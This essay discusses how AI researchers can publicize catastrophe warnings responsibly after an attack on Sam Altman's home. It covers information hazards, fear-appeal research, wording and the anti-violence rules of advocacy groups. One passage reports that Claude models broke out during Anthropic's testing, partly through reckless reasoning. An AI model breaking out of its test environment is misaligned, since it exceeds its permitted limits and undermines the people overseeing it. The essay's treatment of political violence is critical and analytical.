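After the attack on his home, Altman called for de-escalation and asked for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally", according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026). A stronger version of this request would have researchers stop publicizing catastrophe warnings, or publicize them much less. It rests on three premises: warnings can feed violence, researchers can foresee this, and little would be lost if they held back.

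The first premise, that warnings can feed violence, gets little support from the evidence on ITS and more from the evidence on Moreno-Gama. After the Monterrey Tec bombing, Physics Today reported a different view from Jack Levin, a criminologist at Northeastern University, who said killers "are inspired by other killers" and write manifestos mainly to justify themselves and look like heroes. If he is right, news reports about earlier attackers may do more harm than scientists' warnings. The premise could still be true, but the case for restraint depends on the stronger claim that fewer warnings would mean less violence. Experts told Combs that talk of AI as inevitable also makes people desperate. If so, that talk would continue even if researchers stopped issuing warnings.

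The second premise is now hard to deny. In 1986, Drexler could fairly have said that he did not expect a bomber's communiqué to cite him, but no AI researcher can say anything similar after April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted one person who thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but who added that arguments about such high stakes "can be misinterpreted as justification for extreme action".

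Still, a researcher can usually foresee only that someone may react violently. A food regulator who announces that a company has sold poisonous baby milk can foresee that too. The regulator should word the announcement carefully because of the risk of violence, but should still make it. A researcher who knows that a particular listener is talking about murder has a much more specific duty.

The third premise is the weakest. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research given higher priority. Surveys like this can't show that the danger is real, but if the researchers had kept their opinions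 to themselves, voters and officials would be making decisions about AI without knowing that many of the people who study it are afraid of it.

Restraint would also be uneven, because only conscientious researchers would keep quiet. The public would then hear about the danger mostly from people who didn't care whether they exaggerated it.

If one attack is enough to make a subject too dangerous to discuss, a single disturbed person can remove it from public debate. An attacker who believes a warning presumably wants people to hear it. Silence would instead benefit companies that found the warning inconvenient, because every attack in its name would help to silence their critics. Douglas mentioned a similar problem in *Brandenburg*. Police had arrested a speaker when, in his view, the only clear danger was that hecklers would break up the meeting.

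This objection has limits, because most people accept that the risk of violence should sometimes restrict what gets published. Hardly anyone thinks a chemist should post instructions for making nerve gas, for example. So a defender of public warnings has to explain how they differ from such instructions.

### Information hazards

The usual name for this problem, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He calls the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen a data hazard. An idea hazard arises when the general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the details. An attention hazard arises when discussion of a known danger shows an enemy where to look.

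Some catastrophe warnings are hazards of this kind. A biologist who says that one type of engineered virus would be especially deadly may be telling a terrorist what to make. But the warning in Drexler's book gave ITS a reason for violence and, unlike a pathogen's sequence, did not give it the means. ITS had no wish to build replicators, and the book did not help it to build bombs.

Bostrom's closest category is the ideological hazard, in which information leads people astray by combining with their false beliefs or incomplete knowledge. In his example, Bob is committed to doing whatever a certain scripture says and learns, correctly, that it tells him to drink sea water. Similarly, someone might learn that many experts fear extinction from AI and combine this with a false belief that killing an executive would prevent it.

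Bostrom also describes evocation hazards, in which a vivid account triggers psychological processes that a dry one would not. "Grey goo" is a good example, and Drexler came to regret the name.

Even so, the concept of an information hazard fits catastrophe warnings badly. Bostrom's definition excludes harm from false information, so an exaggerated warning is not an information hazard. It also excludes harm from commands, such as a dictator's order to invade a country, and a call for attacks is much like a command. The concept therefore covers mainly true statements, including those of careful speakers, who deserve the least blame. Even an honest warning may not qualify, because nobody yet knows whether its central claim is true.

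The usual remedy, restricting who sees dangerous information, does not work for these warnings. A laboratory can share a pathogen's sequence with only a few trusted colleagues, but a warning meant to win support for a law has to reach the public, including people who are violent. Bostrom also notes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

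Bostrom did not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, so calling a warning an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it. He thought studying existential risks could do more harm than good, though he said one likes to believe the opposite.

### A sum with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10 million people hear a warning about AI, and one in 10 million attacks somebody because of it who would otherwise have stayed peaceful. If each attack kills one person on average, the expected harm is one death:

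10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1 = 1

Suppose the warning also lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, perhaps by making a treaty slightly more likely. That would save 8,000 lives on average, as in the argument for killing an executive.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Changed assumption | Expected lives saved, minus expected deaths |
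|---|---|
| None | 7,999 |
| There are ten times as many attackers | 7,990 |
| The attack also discredits the cause and raises the chance of extinction by one in 10 million | 7,199 |
| The warning is as likely to raise the chance of extinction by one in a million as to lower it by that much | −1 |
| The danger is so remote that the warning lowers it by only one in 10 trillion | About −1 |

The result in this example depends mostly on whether the danger is real and whether the warning reduces it, and hardly at all on the number of violent readers. On the last row's assumption, which may be about right for grey goo, one death would outweigh the benefit. An attack's political effects could also matter far more than the harm to its direct victims.

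Warnings are far from certain to reduce the danger. If this one has a 51% chance of helping and otherwise does equal harm, it saves an expected 160 lives, but if the chance is 49%, it leads to an expected 160 deaths. Alexander points out that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had those companies. They built the technology despite their fears, and some may even have entered the field because of them.

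A calculation of consequences is no more reliable when it favours publishing a warning than when it favours killing an executive. But someone who publishes an honest warning injures nobody directly, can correct it later, and leaves other people to decide what to do, whereas a murderer makes that decision alone and cannot reverse it.

Calculations like this can also support censorship, because if the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny probability is enough to justify silencing almost anyone. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court weighed the gravity of an evil, "discounted by its improbability", against the loss of free speech, and upheld the convictions of American Communist leaders. Douglas complained in *Brandenburg* that this approach had distorted the law beyond recognition.

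The 8,000 lives don't excuse exaggeration, because that figure comes from comparing a warning with silence, and the exaggerator could have given an honest warning instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that exaggeration raises the benefit to 8,800 lives if people believe it and reduces it to zero if they find out. Exaggeration then has a lower expected benefit than honesty if the chance of being found out is above about 9%. By Drexler's account, exaggerated fears did similar damage to the credibility of molecular manufacturing.

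This calculation also leaves out how exaggeration affects the most frightened listeners. People who hear that AI might cause extinction within decades have time to campaign for a treaty, but if they are wrongly told that it will certainly happen next year, they may conclude that lawful methods are too slow.

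## How to publicize AI catastrophe warnings in light of this record

A researcher who decides to publish a catastrophe warning still has to choose how to word it, whom to name in it and how to answer readers who talk about violence. Nobody has tested how these choices affect the number of attacks, and such a test is probably impossible. If a warning turned one reader in 10 million violent and better wording halved that rate, a trial comparing the two wordings would need about 470 million readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers therefore have to rely on experiments about health and politics, and on a few cases.

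### Conditions and probabilities

Conditions matter partly because they change the number. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will build superhuman AI within 20 years, and a 20% chance that it would kill everyone if they did. The overall chance of extinction by this route is 10%:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Someone who hears "20%" without the condition will think the danger is twice as large as the researcher does. Quoting only "10%" avoids this but leaves out that the danger depends on a decision to build something.

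Newcomers probably most need to hear the condition attached to a risk estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard talk and discussion about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them. The audience chose to attend and the study had no comparison group, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. The question was about the risk from "unimpeded" AI development, and a headline saying that the audience put the chance of catastrophe at 70% would omit that condition.

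People who quote a warning can easily drop its conditions, as ITS did with Drexler's. Researchers can make this harder by putting the condition at the start of the sentence that states the danger, but no wording can stop people from inventing quotations. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce a ban. He complains in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that critics replaced his words with made-up quotations about bombing data centres, and even about using nuclear weapons on them.

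A warning is easier to examine when it states a probability. Hall reports two statements from September 2026. Readers can question Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, but Coxon's "gambling with our lives" could mean almost any level of risk. Mowshowitz thinks it is acceptable to say "if X, then Y" without a number when the speaker puts the chance above about 90%. That seems too lenient, because readers can't tell whether such a statement means 91% or certainty, and the most frightened of them may act as if the outcome were certain.

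A number can mislead readers because it looks like a measurement. There are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to calculate a probability, so the researcher should say that the figure is a judgement. A number also doesn't necessarily calm people. Moreno-Gama was frightened by a 25% chance of catastrophe.

### What would reduce the danger, and what readers can do

Psychologists have done hundreds of experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that try to make people act by frightening them about a danger. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who had received a frightening message with those of people who had received a milder one or none.

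Some of the messages included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will work. These messages moved people towards the recommendation by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Messages without an efficacy statement still moved people towards it, by an average of 0.21. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received an efficacy statement scored higher than about 67% of the comparison group, and the average person whose message lacked one scored higher than about 58%.

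Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined which assurance helps. They used 158 comparisons with 19,736 people.

| Content of the frightening message | Effect with it (standard deviations) | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the recommended action works | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Says that people are able to do it | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Telling people that a vaccine prevents tetanus therefore seems to help more than telling them that getting vaccinated is easy. Most of this evidence compares different studies, which may differ in other ways. But in 19 comparisons where experimenters varied the assurances, frightening messages with assurances did better than those without by 0.79 standard deviations.

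These results apply to AI only loosely. About 80% of the messages concerned health, where a person who takes the advice usually protects herself. Someone who writes to a legislator about AI is no safer unless many other people, in several countries, do something similar. Messages about environmental problems are a closer match, and their average effect was only 0.06, from 11 comparisons. Changing what people say is also easier than changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one study that measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

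None of these reviews measured support for violence. The closest finding, from *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000), is that strong fear combined with little assurance produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding the subject. A hopeless warning is therefore much more likely to make people stop listening than to make them attack anyone. This evidence gives researchers a good reason to mention effective lawful action, but it is a guess that doing so will also prevent violence.

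An assurance also has to be true. Yudkowsky proposes gathering the specialized chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He tells readers that driving an AI company out of their own city would not protect their families. That is less comforting than telling them that every small action helps, but it more accurately reflects what he believes.

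Talk of hope can mislead people if the danger is great and the remedy unlikely. Researchers can avoid this by separating the claim that a treaty would greatly reduce the risk from the claim that governments will probably agree to one. Someone who believes only the first should say so. But some readers may then conclude that lawful methods have already failed. Moreno-Gama told Mills that people had to exhaust peaceful means first, and a desperate person may decide quite early that those means are exhausted. Researchers should therefore be very reluctant to name a date after which campaigning will be pointless.

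### Criticizing decisions instead of people

After the attack on Altman's home, Mowshowitz asked people worried about AI to stop calling its developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they thought the words were accurate, and to stop saying that the companies had brought violence on themselves. He defended blunt statements about cause and effect, arguing that someone who believes everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI should say so, but should not call everyone who tries to build it a mass murderer. That accusation gives readers people to punish as well as a reason to oppose a project.

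Some experimental evidence supports caution about violent language. In survey experiments published in 2014, the American political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed people political messages with either mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, or neutral wording. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, though not among people in general. AI warnings are political speech too, so these results are more relevant than those about vaccines. But Kalmoe measured only opinions, and very few people who express support for violence ever commit any. He also didn't test words as strong as "murderer".

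Yudkowsky's own practice is mixed. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, he told *The New York Times* that AI developers were "crazed mad scientists driving headlong toward disaster". He considered OpenAI's management worse than the rest and some Anthropic employees better, but said the law should treat them all the same. He could have made his point about the law just as clearly without the insult.

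*You can't trust violence* rejects attacks on AI companies but accuses them of "recklessly and criminally" endangering everyone. It says it is "simply a fact" that AI poses unacceptable risks. A commenter objected that "unacceptable" is a judgement, and that followers of dangerous ideologies also regard their core beliefs as facts.

Impersonal criticism can let people who make bad decisions hide behind their institutions. If a chief executive overruled a safety team, a critic should say who did it and when, but has no reason to say where the executive lives. Two days after the attack, police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with Altman. According to a post Mowshowitz quotes, the *San Francisco Standard* printed Altman's address and a picture of his house in its report of a possible second attack.

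### Rejecting violence, with reasons

Statements by leaders can influence what their followers say about violence. In their 2022 book *Radical American Partisanship*, Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, also a political scientist, report an experiment in which some Americans read a short statement by Joe Biden or Donald Trump condemning violence. They approved of violence less than people who read no such statement. Again, the experiment measured opinions and not attacks. An AI researcher has far fewer followers than a president, but may have great influence over a few devoted readers.

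In their statements after April 2026, the Future of Life Institute said only that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate, PauseAI gave a moral reason against violence, and Yudkowsky gave mainly practical ones. Mowshowitz defends this emphasis on practical arguments because nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral, and it is less obvious that it fails. But Moreno-Gama gave only practical objections when Mills asked him about killing Altman. A statement should therefore include the moral reason, even if it seems obvious.

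The practical reason against violence has to address what a potential attacker believes. Yudkowsky compared violence against AI companies to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* replied that an attacker would not see himself in this comparison, because he thinks Altman is helping to cause the danger. The commenter suggested comparing the attacker to someone who attacks smokers to stop his daughter's cancer from returning. Another commenter wanted a much shorter version of the essay, focused on the point that only worldwide control of AI chips would be enough.

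Yudkowsky also addressed "impressionable young people" who see themselves as humanity's defenders. He told them that opponents who taunt them for being peaceful do so because violence would help the opponents' side. This may be more persuasive than a general condemnation because it appeals to what readers already care about, though nobody has tested this.

Condemning violence in a text doesn't stop militants from using the rest of it. Joy condemned Kaczynski's bombings, and ITS printed the condemnation along with the passages it wanted to use. Researchers who repeatedly disavow violence may also give the impression that their views naturally lead to it. One clear statement against violence that is easy to find is probably better than a disclaimer in every article.

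### Correcting a warning

ITS was still quoting Drexler's original grey goo warning years after he had corrected it. A researcher can, with little effort, make a correction harder to miss by adding a dated notice to the top of the online copy of the original warning and writing to the journalists and campaigners who still quote it. If the warning appeared in a bestseller or a television interview, the correction should go to the same audience.

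AI warnings need this more than grey goo did, because they often contain dates and refer to systems that companies replace within months. Sometimes people who quoted a reassurance need to correct that too. Hall reports that in July 2026 Anthropic described break-ins by its Claude models during testing as failures of operations more than of alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people want). In September, after finding a fourth incident, the company concluded that faulty test set-ups had made the break-ins possible, but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had also contributed.

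Opponents can treat a correction as a confession, as ITS did when it exaggerated how much Drexler had taken back. A good correction therefore states which parts of the warning still stand. There is no evidence that a correction would prevent violence, but without one, people would go on believing something false.

### How CERN answered fears about black holes

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, published papers to answer fears about its collider. Gerardo Herrera Corral, who heads Mexico's only experiment there, told Phillips that "top-level physicists" also answered the public's emails themselves. He thought all scientists should do this work, even though it comes on top of their other work.

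Non-physicists could follow CERN's main argument. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, and many of these collisions are more energetic than the collider's. If such collisions made black holes that swallowed planets, the Earth would already be gone. Critics replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, but one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes, and that astronomers can see very old stars of both kinds.

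Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies extinction risks, and two colleagues objected that when an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, the chance that the argument itself contains a mistake is probably much larger. This is a good reason to publish the full argument, as the physicists did, so that others can look for the mistake.

Nobody seems to have measured whether CERN's replies calmed the people who were afraid, and two men sued in Hawaii to stop the collider. Still, CERN treated frightened people as able to follow an argument, and its replies left a public record that journalists could check.

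AI researchers can reply to worried people as CERN did, but will find it harder to reassure them. CERN could point out that collisions like those it planned already happen in nature, whereas superhuman AI has no natural precedent. A researcher who believes the danger is real can't honestly write back that everything will be fine, but can still correct particular errors, such as the claim that extinction is certain to come next year or that one company holds the secret.

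Yudkowsky and Soares have done something similar to CERN. Lawfare notes that their book comes with extensive online material answering objections, although it considers their central thesis unproven. The main drawback is the time needed to answer letters. CERN had a large staff to do this, but a single author may receive more letters than one person can read. However, people who answer letters individually may notice when a correspondent starts to talk about violence.

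### One invented warning in two versions

Both of these versions put the chance that superhuman AI would kill everyone at one in five.

> The murderers who run the AI companies are building a machine smarter than all of us. There is a one in five chance that it will kill everyone. They will never stop, and we are almost out of time.

> If companies use today's methods to build AI that is far more capable than people, I think there is about a one in five chance that it will kill everyone. Other researchers give much lower or much higher figures. An international ban on building such systems, with inspections of large data centres, would greatly reduce the danger. Governments have not agreed to one, and persuading them will be hard. You can help by asking your representatives to support it. Threatening or attacking anyone over this is wrong, and it would not stop the work, because others would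 carry it on.

The second version puts the condition at the start of the sentence that gives the number, so anyone who wants to drop the condition has to cut the sentence. The words "today's methods" imply that better methods might change the estimate. The next sentence identifies the figure as one researcher's opinion.

The second version drops "murderers" because the word accuses people of killings that haven't happened. It also drops "They will never stop" because the writer can't know that. It still names the companies, since readers need to know who is building the technology. The first version describes a terrible danger, no lawful way to prevent it and a group of guilty individuals, which is most of the argument for an attack. A reader only has to add that violence would help. The second version describes a lawful remedy and states that violence would not help.

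The sentence about governments is there to avoid overstating the hope. "Almost out of time" has no replacement, because it hurries readers without giving them any information. A writer who has an estimate of the date should give it as a range.

The second version is about three times as long, and a newspaper would probably print only its first sentence, so that sentence has to be accurate on its own. The rejection of violence comes at the end, where an editor could easily cut it, so the writer should also publish it separately.

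### What AI safety groups do

The campaign groups that Moreno-Gama had contact with had rules against violence before the attack. The following comparison draws on Goldman's reporting and the groups' own statements.

| Group | Rules | Response to the April 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | No violence and no illegal protest | Condemned it, banned the suspect and described his activity on its server |
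| PauseAI US | The same, and it vets volunteers and controls its messaging | Its director condemned it and answered reporters' questions |
| Stop AI | No violence, but members may break the law in peaceful protests | Condemned it and described its contact with the suspect |

*You can't trust violence* reports that Stop AI counts attacks on property as violence, and gives good reasons for doing so. Such attacks can escalate, and a fire in a building that looks empty may injure someone. Most people will also see a group that damages property as violent, however it defines the word.

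The groups have enforced their rules mostly by expelling people. Holly Elmore told Goldman that she threw out Stop AI's two founders because they wanted civil disobedience that involved breaking the law. Stop AI later removed the same two men after what it called "provocative statements regarding violence", according to KTVZ. Expulsion protects the group, but it may also cut a troubled person off from the people best placed to restrain him. *You can't trust violence* recounts how its author phoned AI companies to warn their security teams when one of the founders disappeared. Groups also need a plan for what happens after an expulsion, because the person they expel may become more dangerous.

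Mowshowitz thought PauseAI still needed to take its rhetoric more seriously. After the attack, the group claimed to be the "peaceful path" that prevents such events, and he objected that this risked inflaming the situation. The claim may be true, but someone who dislikes PauseAI could hear it as a threat that more violence will follow if the group fails.

### The case that tone makes little difference

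A one in five chance that everyone will die is alarming in any tone. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's criticism of campaigners is largely about such claims, not how they are worded. She told Goldman that Elmore "never" advocates violence in a 2024 documentary but is "raising the stakes about doom". Only silence or a lower estimate would answer that objection, and a researcher can't honestly lower an estimate to sound less frightening.

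Experiments also give some support to the view that wording matters little. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts read different articles about AI safety. Results were similar across the articles, and concern rose only slightly, too little to establish that the articles had any effect. But many of these experts presumably had firm opinions already, and the newcomers at Harvard changed their minds much more readily.

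Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of highly frightening and moderately frightening messages in 21 samples. The difference was −0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.34 to 0.24, so extra fear had no clear effect. This is a good argument for restraint, because if extra alarm doesn't persuade more people, a researcher loses little by leaving it out. Someone who thinks tone is unimportant could also cite this result.

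The causes of violence may also lie mostly outside the AI debate. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, described the attack on Altman's home as part of an escalation in anti-technology violence that had gone on quietly for years. Mowshowitz points out that political violence has become a more prominent threat in the United States on many issues, a trend AI can't explain. The worst reaction he saw came from members of the public on Instagram, who cheered the attack for reasons unrelated to extinction. Yet Axios found no clear trend of AI-related violence as of April 2026, so there are still too few attacks to show what drives them.

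Yudkowsky argues that leaders should ask their followers to behave, but that nobody can reasonably expect every follower to listen, because some people are mentally ill. He is right that careful wording won't stop every attacker. But small average effects don't show that tone never matters, because attackers are not average readers. The violent metaphors Kalmoe tested mainly affected people who were already aggressive, and a researcher who writes for millions will reach some people like that.
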